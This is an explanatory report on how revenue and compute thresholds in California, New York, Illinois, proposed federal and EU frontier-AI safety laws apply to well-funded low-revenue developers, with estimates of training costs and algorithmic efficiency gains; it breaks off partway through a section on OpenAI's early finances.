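# How AI developers with little revenue could reach frontier-level dangerous capabilities

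## The revenue tests in AI safety law and who falls below them

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models. The three laws share most of their wording. Each applies to developers that train models with an exceptionally large amount of computing, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that also pass a revenue test, meaning they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A low-revenue developer is an organisation that builds AI models and has less revenue than that, however much money its investors have given it.

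Suppose a company has raised $5 billion and investors value it at $30 billion. Over three years it has spent $1.5 billion on AI development, mostly on computing, and has trained a model that exceeds the laws' computing threshold and is nearly as good as the best in the world. Last year it sold $200 million worth of access to that model. In California, this company must publish a short fact sheet when it releases the model, must report certain serious incidents, and must not punish whistleblowers. But because its revenue is low, it doesn't have to publish a plan for finding out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it faces no civil penalty under the law if it never publishes the fact sheet.

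Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the computing used to train a model is measured in total FLOP. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers can use existing models to build capable new ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, at a small part of the original cost, and distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can also improve results without training by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or cooperating copies.

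A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. The state laws use the term "catastrophic risk" instead, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

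### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold and, for developers who meet it, a revenue threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes, but it is less clear how this applies to someone who fine-tunes another company's model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

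The second definition counts all revenue, not only revenue from AI. A retailer with $2 billion in annual sales that trained one frontier model would immediately be a large frontier developer, while a company that only builds AI might not be. The test also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a high-revenue conglomerate can therefore meet the test, but a start-up does not take on the revenue of a technology company that holds a minority stake without control. Investment does not count as revenue on any ordinary reading. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company does not become large until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would first become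 large on 1 January 2028.

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model. A low-revenue developer's report need only include a contact channel, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

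Large developers have many more duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test for them, reduce the risk, protect unreleased weights from theft and decide whether to release a model. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months.

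Two features of the law make the gap between the tiers wider than these lists suggest. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, even for duties that both tiers share. A low-revenue developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. Developers must also publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to outsiders. A low-revenue developer that trains a frontier model and keeps it for its own use therefore has nothing to publish, and it has no internal-use assessments to send. Officials would learn of the model from a whistleblower or after an incident, and the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

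### How the line came to be $500 million

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out, including yearly outside audits, safety protocols before training and a mandatory way to shut a model down. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

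Late amendments to California's SB 53 raised its revenue threshold to $500 million, from $100 million in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had earlier passed. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, attributes the amendments to "opposition concerns". They also dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. The Attorney General lost a proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The higher revenue threshold was therefore part of a bargain, and the analysis does not tie it to any estimate of which companies could build dangerous models.

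In one of its findings, in AGORA's copy, the legislature wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which treats being small and being behind as if they went together. In another, it acknowledged that they may not always, and that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. New legislation may then be necessary, it added.

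The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The upper tier is meant to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", but revenue is only one sign of resources. The invented company is well-resourced, with billions in the bank, yet the present definition does not cover it because its sales are only $200 million.

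### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a spending test. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted at the time that this could cover a different group of companies than California's law. The invented company would have been covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace the spending test with California's revenue test. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026).

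The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the switch narrowed the class of developers under the heavier duties. The same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and dropped a clause on models distilled from frontier models. Commentators have mostly discussed the result as a gain in consistency. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), for example, presents it as harmonisation in place of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. That is fair, but the amendment also removed the only test then in American law that was based on a developer's spending.

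The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps only two features of the state's own design, a shorter reporting deadline and a register. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of the office that oversees them. Again, only large developers face penalties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

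Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. The main addition is an audit requirement, which California had dropped. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's text before signature, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Dunne (2026), a commentary from George Washington University, says no other American jurisdiction requires this and treats the three statutes as an apparently deliberate set, with each adding to the last. If so, the revenue test now matters more than it did in California alone. It determined who had to publish a framework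 in 2025, and from 2028 it will also determine whose framework an outsider checks.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers with revenue over the familiar threshold of $500 million would have to publish a framework and submit to audits by federally licensed bodies, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

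Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also count a developer as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The states have no such revenue minimum. A laboratory with a frontier model and no revenue would therefore have no duties under the federal rules for frontier developers, not even to report incidents. While the federal override of state law lasted, it could also escape the states' lighter duties.

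Within weeks, the sponsors changed course with their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on 23 July 2026 and went to two committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the floor for ordinary frontier developers and redefines the upper tier around spending. A large frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and hire an auditor to check that it complies. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also let a licensed organisation judge whether its precautions are adequate.

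To fall in either tier, a developer must meet both of its conditions, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would be neither large nor very large. Under the bill, the responsible official could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

Neither text had settled the federal position by the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Federal thresholds could therefore replace the state ones before Illinois's audits begin.

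### The European Union's test

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does, based on factors such as its measured abilities and number of users. The developer's revenue affects only the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

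*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, across these laws and bills pending in other states, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The laws and bills still differ on which developers should have to do so, as the invented company's position under each one shows.

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test for the upper tier | Invented company |
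|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | Light duties only |
| New York RAISE, as first passed | 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on computing | Full duties |
| New York RAISE, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Light duties only |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Light duties only |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue; floor of $50 million for any duty | Light duties only |
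| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent, in 36 months | Framework and compliance audit, but not the top tier |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Full duties, if it offers the model in the EU |

### Four ways to fall outside the full duties

A developer can be exempt from the full duties of the three state laws because its revenue is too low. The invented company, for example, has trained a frontier model and owes the light duties, and only the $500 million revenue condition exempts it from the rest.

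A developer can also fall outside these laws' requirements because its model took too little computing to train. If its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under these laws, even if it earns $100 billion a year. California only encourages it to report incidents. Many developers are in this position, since only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Their models may also become more capable as better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

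Public bodies and some universities fall outside these laws for reasons unrelated to revenue. The New York and Illinois texts apply to "persons", defined to cover nongovernmental organisations, so they leave out government laboratories. New York also exempts Empire AI, a public research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California's chapter does not define "person" or exempt universities, so a private university that trained a frontier model would seem to be a frontier developer, and its tuition fees could help push its revenue over the $500 million threshold.

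The remaining way for a developer to escape these laws is to operate from abroad, where they are hard to enforce. Crowell & Moring read the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". But to collect a penalty, a state attorney general has to bring a civil action, and a $1 million judgment would have little effect on a company with no staff, customers or assets in the United States. If that company has published its weights, users in Illinois can keep running their copies whatever an Illinois court decides.

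Only the first of these gaps is due to revenue. If the $500 million condition were removed from the statute and nothing else changed, the invented company's duties would change a great deal, but a government laboratory in New York would see no change. A foreign company with a frontier model and small sales would acquire the full duties on paper and could probably go on ignoring them. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still have no duties, because its model falls below the compute threshold.

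## What training a near-frontier model costs and how fast the cost falls

Anyone can turn the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP into an approximate sum of money. The calculation needs three numbers:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour × price of a chip-hour

Useful FLOP is the hardest of the three to estimate. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 to 2025, can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In real training runs it does less than half that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25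 FLOP would cost a tenth as much, or $14 million.

Two dollars was a fair price for a large customer in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2026 it was low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two figures for mid-October, $2.74 from actual transactions and $3.53 from advertised rates. Nvidia's newer B200 is faster but much dearer. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, quotes a median posted price of $6.22 an hour for August, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price at $9.52 on 28 November. On Nvidia's specifications a B200 does about 2.25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. If developers can use the same share of it in training, the same run looks like this:

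| Chip and price | Price per hour | Useful FLOP per second | Chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, original assumption | $2.00 | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $190 million |
| H100, advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $245 million |
| B200, posted median, August 2026 | $6.22 | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $192 million |
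| B200, implied, November 2026 | $9.52 | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $294 million |

So better chips did not make the run cheaper for someone renting in 2026, because demand pushed rental prices up. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median posted price of the newest generation rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of the rise may come from changes in which chip models the providers listed. Over a longer period hardware has become far cheaper for the work it does, but a company that rents in a shortage sees little of that gain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the company's P100 of 2016, which works out at roughly 1.5 times a year.

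A company with little revenue benefits greatly from renting because it pays only for the hours it uses. It does not need to own a cluster like Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the cost of Colossus's hardware at $7 billion in March 2025, and found that the hardware cost of the leading cluster had been growing by a factor of 1.9 each year.

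### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in AI is much lower than any in the table. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024, cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek (2024) used the same formula, multiplying 2.788 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

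The number of chip-hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a "mixture of experts". It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Dividing that by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, a little under the rate assumed above. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict a similar 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that DeepSeek's design "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws".

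The run was cheap mainly because it was small. It used about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size at DeepSeek's own rate and price would have cost about $162 million. People were surprised that so little computing produced such a good model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had taken 30.84 million hours on the faster H100, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's run, for performance that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as comparable or worse. So at the end of 2024, a developer could come close to the best public models while staying far below the compute threshold that California adopted nine months later.

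Becoming a company that can train such a model costs more than $5.6 million. DeepSeek wrote that this sum covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes.) The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek ran the job on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and priced the time as if it had rented them.

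After pre-training V3, DeepSeek used distillation to transfer reasoning ability into it from a teacher model in the R1 series, which DeepSeek had trained to work through problems at length. The published total includes 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, for all of V3's post-training, but nothing for making the teacher model, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They argue that regulators should count everything a developer spends on computing for a project, including teacher models, discarded branches and repeated attempts, because a narrower rule would let a developer move costs out of the final run and look small. They would exempt open models that a developer downloads free from someone else.

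### From the final run to the whole programme

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that "as much as 90% of the true costs" come before the final training run. These costs include data curation, software development, experiments, test runs and failed attempts. At that ratio, the whole programme behind the $139 million run would cost about $1.4 billion, close to what the invented company in the previous section spent over three years.

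Appenzeller and Perault give no breakdown or method for the 90%, and "as much as" makes it an upper figure. They also have an interest in the matter, because their firm invests in AI start-ups and their article argues that laws should use revenue thresholds, since a test based on spending would catch young companies. Their example still shows how little a final training run can cost compared with the research behind it. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama 70B on about a million worked solutions from R1. Appenzeller and Perault put the final run at under $1,000 and all the research by both companies that led up to it at about $1 billion. The formula gives about $600 for the run if a solution averages 1,000 tokens. Such solutions often run to several thousand tokens, so a few thousand dollars may be more accurate, but that is still a tiny fraction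 of the research cost.

A company that follows others does not have to repeat all of their research. If a leader spends a year finding out which of ten designs works and then publishes the answer, the follower pays for only that design. DeepSeek published a detailed account of V3, as Meta did for Llama, and a competitor can start from either. The leading American companies now publish much less, so how much a follower saves depends on whose methods it copies. The 90% figure probably overstates the cost of reaching a level of capability when others have published how they reached it, but it may be about right for a company trying to reach a new level.

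Leading developers disclose almost nothing about individual training runs, and the best current figures are for total spending. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate close to $40 billion. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. These totals presumably include the cost of serving customers, which is very large for a popular model, so they are not research budgets. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends enough to pay for a 10^26 FLOP run every one to three days. A run at the states' threshold therefore costs far less than the richest companies can afford.

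Three years earlier, one of the world's leading AI developers spent $433 million on computing in a year, less than the revenue threshold California now uses to classify a developer as large.

### How researchers measure falling compute needs

The formula's first term, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability, also falls over time as researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by finding better model designs, training methods and data. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can reach last year's level with a third of the FLOP.

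The usual way to measure this is to collect published models and look back. A widely cited estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. A known relationship, the scaling law, links a model's prediction error to its number of parameters N and its quantity of training data D. With a small constant left out, it is

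error = A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues let the "effective" N and D grow by a constant percentage each year even when the real ones stayed the same, and asked what growth rate fitted the models best. Their answer was that the computing needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly threefold a year, within a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

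The method assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any one date, which is false, and that progress depends only on time and is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, the lead author of the earlier study, acknowledges that the first assumption could have made the estimate far too high or far too low. With updated data, the interval around the threefold estimate has widened to between 1.5 and 64.

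The assumption about scale matters more for low-revenue developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains it with a straight line that relates a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute. Better methods could raise the whole line, which would help all developers equally, or make it steeper, which would help those with large budgets more.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much computing each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements were minor. The large gains came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times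 as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The other was a correction to how developers split a compute budget between model size and training data. In the smallest models, the switch to the transformer and all the other improvements tested together saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

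Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain from better algorithms of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, when they extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP. Their trend line gives that amount of compute for a typical notable model of 2023, though the largest runs of that time used far more. The two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware. They conclude that developers with large computing budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than developers with small budgets.

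Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI called heroic when discussing an earlier version. They also ran no experiments on data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless treats their main point, that progress so far has favoured large scales, as settled. It warns that even much better algorithms might bring little benefit until developers have enough computing power to exploit them.

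In this argument, however, a small player is one with little computing power, and a developer with little revenue can still have a lot of it. A start-up that spends $139 million of its investors' money on a run of 10^26 FLOP is operating at a large enough scale to get the full benefit of the improvements. The finding matters more for a developer that hopes to wait and reach the same ability with a few million dollars. Even then, going from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is a single factor of ten, so the loss of benefit should be modest.

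### Newer estimates, from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Two experiments reported gains well below threefold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets. Better data had cut the computing needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. Gundlach's follow-up to the earlier study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

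Patel and Han's models were tiny, and they note that some improvements help only large ones. They also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They credit these two methods with many of the gains of the past two years, so their number is probably too low for the field as a whole. But every recipe and data set in the experiment was public, so a new company with no secrets of its own could have had all of that improvement for free.

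Estimates based on current benchmark scores are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least computing that any model has yet used to reach each of several scores on a combined index of tests. One weighting of the scores gives a 60-fold yearly fall in the computing needed, which would halve it every two months. The median across scores is 16-fold, and Epoch AI lists the overall guess of the report's author, Aaron Scher, as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A LessWrong commenter thought the headline figure too high, but threefold too low for developers who are catching up.

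The figures of 1.6 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured the computing needed to match a score that someone else has already reached. A developer can do that by distilling the model that reached it, and the computing used to train that model isn't counted in the developer's total. A developer can also tune a model to do well on known tests without improving it as much at anything else. Patel and Han measured only training from scratch on ordinary text. Neither figure alone is right for a study of low-revenue developers, since some of them train from scratch and others build on existing models.

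Estimates of algorithmic progress can agree while measuring different things. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examined three that all came out near threefold or fourfold a year and argued that the agreement was a coincidence. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the price of running a finished model. For a fixed benchmark score, that price has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. This helps someone who wants to use a capable model, but it doesn't show that training one has become cheaper at the same rate.

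Ho's own best guess in the February essay is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This guess covers all stages of training and includes better data. Ho says it might change from one day to the next.

### Two years of falling cost

With a threefold gain every year and the price of a chip-hour held at $2, the $139 million run costs $46 million after one year and $15 million after two. The other estimates give very different results:

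| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range | The $139 million run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | $56 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget | 2.1× | None given as a yearly rate | $32 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× | $15 million |
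| Ho's 2026 guess, from Epoch AI | All training, better data included | 10× | 2× to 50× | $1.4 million |
| Scher's guess, as listed by Epoch AI | Matching a score already reached | 20× | 2× to 200× | $350,000 |

Taken literally, the two ends of Ho's interval alone give costs of $35 million and $56,000, so no single row of this table is a sound basis for a law. The lower rows also assume that a rate from recent years will hold at a level of ability where no one has yet measured it, and Gundlach and colleagues specifically warn against this. The efficiency of recent models seems to grow by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but shows only a single doubling and then no growth when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

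Higher chip prices would offset some of the saving. At the October 2026 transaction price, the $15 million becomes $21 million. The cost of the rest of the programme may not fall with that of the final run, since better training methods don't make staff cheaper.

The fall in required compute also affects which developers the laws cover. Suppose an ability initially takes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same ability takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, and a developer who reaches it with that much compute is no longer a frontier developer in those states. After two years it takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the requirement drops below the American threshold within the first year. Later developers would therefore tend to fall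 below the compute threshold, whatever their revenue, and the revenue test would matter mostly for those who reached the ability early.

### Who gains when costs fall

Falling costs help rich and poor developers alike. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this effect, p = f(i), where i is the dollars a developer invests in computing and p is the performance it gets. The function combines hardware prices, which determine how many FLOP the money buys, with algorithmic efficiency, which determines what performance those FLOP produce. For any given investment, performance rises every year.

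As f rises, a fixed level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A fixed sum of money also buys better performance each year (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore reach new abilities while smaller ones reach the abilities the largest already had.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a certain level. The largest investor gets it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then, the largest investor's models perform far above that level.

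The costs above give rough dates for the sequence. Suppose X needs 10^26 FLOP today. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer with $50 million for a final run reaches X in about a year, one with $5 million in three years, and one with $500,000 in five. The developer with $5 million would need about 17 months at a tenfold yearly gain, and more than seven years at Patel and Han's figure of 1.57.

Past training costs broadly fit the access effect. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, with a final training run that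 cost $5.6 million, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

Meanwhile, the leading developers have pulled ahead in spending. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, Anthropic's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, compared with threefold for a company with a constant budget. This evidence gives little reason to expect a small developer to catch up with the richest.

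If an ability is dangerous above a fixed level, a developer does not have to match the leader to pose that danger. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon can still do so after someone else has built a much better one. The leader's advantage reduces the danger only if the leader, or someone with access to its models, uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before a weaker one can exploit it. The level needed for a successful attack would then rise with the frontier. They are more doubtful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. A fixed threshold therefore describes biological weapons better than it describes cyberattacks.

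Pilz and colleagues' model first assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers share the same methods, and that each developer can use only the models it has trained itself. They then relax these assumptions. In practice, the leading developers increase their budgets and keep some methods secret. Secrecy slows the access effect, while bigger budgets mostly increase the leaders' advantage and bring forward the date when someone first reaches X. The third assumption understates how fast access spreads, because a developer who publishes a model's weights immediately gives its abilities to people who could never have paid for the training. Anyone who steals the weights gets the same abilities.

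Some dangerous abilities may need little computing. Pilz and colleagues expect most of them to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second would take 69 hours to do that much computing, which would cost $139 at $2 an hour. A specialised biological model of that size would fall outside every compute threshold and spending test in these laws.

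For large general-purpose models, the analysis by Pilz and colleagues is somewhat reassuring for regulators, because it implies that only a few developers will encounter a new danger first and that governments will have some time before others follow. But those few will be the developers that invest the most in computing. The variable i in the model is money spent, and the result is the same whether that money came from customers or shareholders.

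## Startups that reached the frontier before they had large revenues

Investors have already funded the development of leading models at companies with few customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each released one of the world's best models after a calendar year when its own sales were below $500 million. The state laws did not exist then, so the verdicts below apply today's tests to past releases.

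| Model and release date | Developer's revenue in the previous calendar year | Capital raised or promised by then | Training compute | Over $500 million? | Over 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | $28 million (reported) | About $13 billion from Microsoft (reported) | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP (estimated) | No | No |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Under $87 million (estimated) | Over $6 billion (reported) | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP (rough estimate) | No | No |
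| xAI's Grok 3, February 2025 | Under $100 million (estimated) | About $12 billion (reported) | About 4 × 10^26 FLOP (estimated) | No alone, yes with affiliates | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | $380 million to $400 million (reported) | Over $14 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | No | Unknown |

The compute figures are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The two oldest models had little chance of passing the compute test. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 executive order, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that no model on the market had reached it at the time.

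### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, according to Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). That is less than 6% of the revenue threshold. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes company documents that projected costs for the same year of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. By that projection, OpenAI was spending about $15 on computing and data for every dollar it earned. It had around 300 employees, and GPT-4 was already in beta testing.

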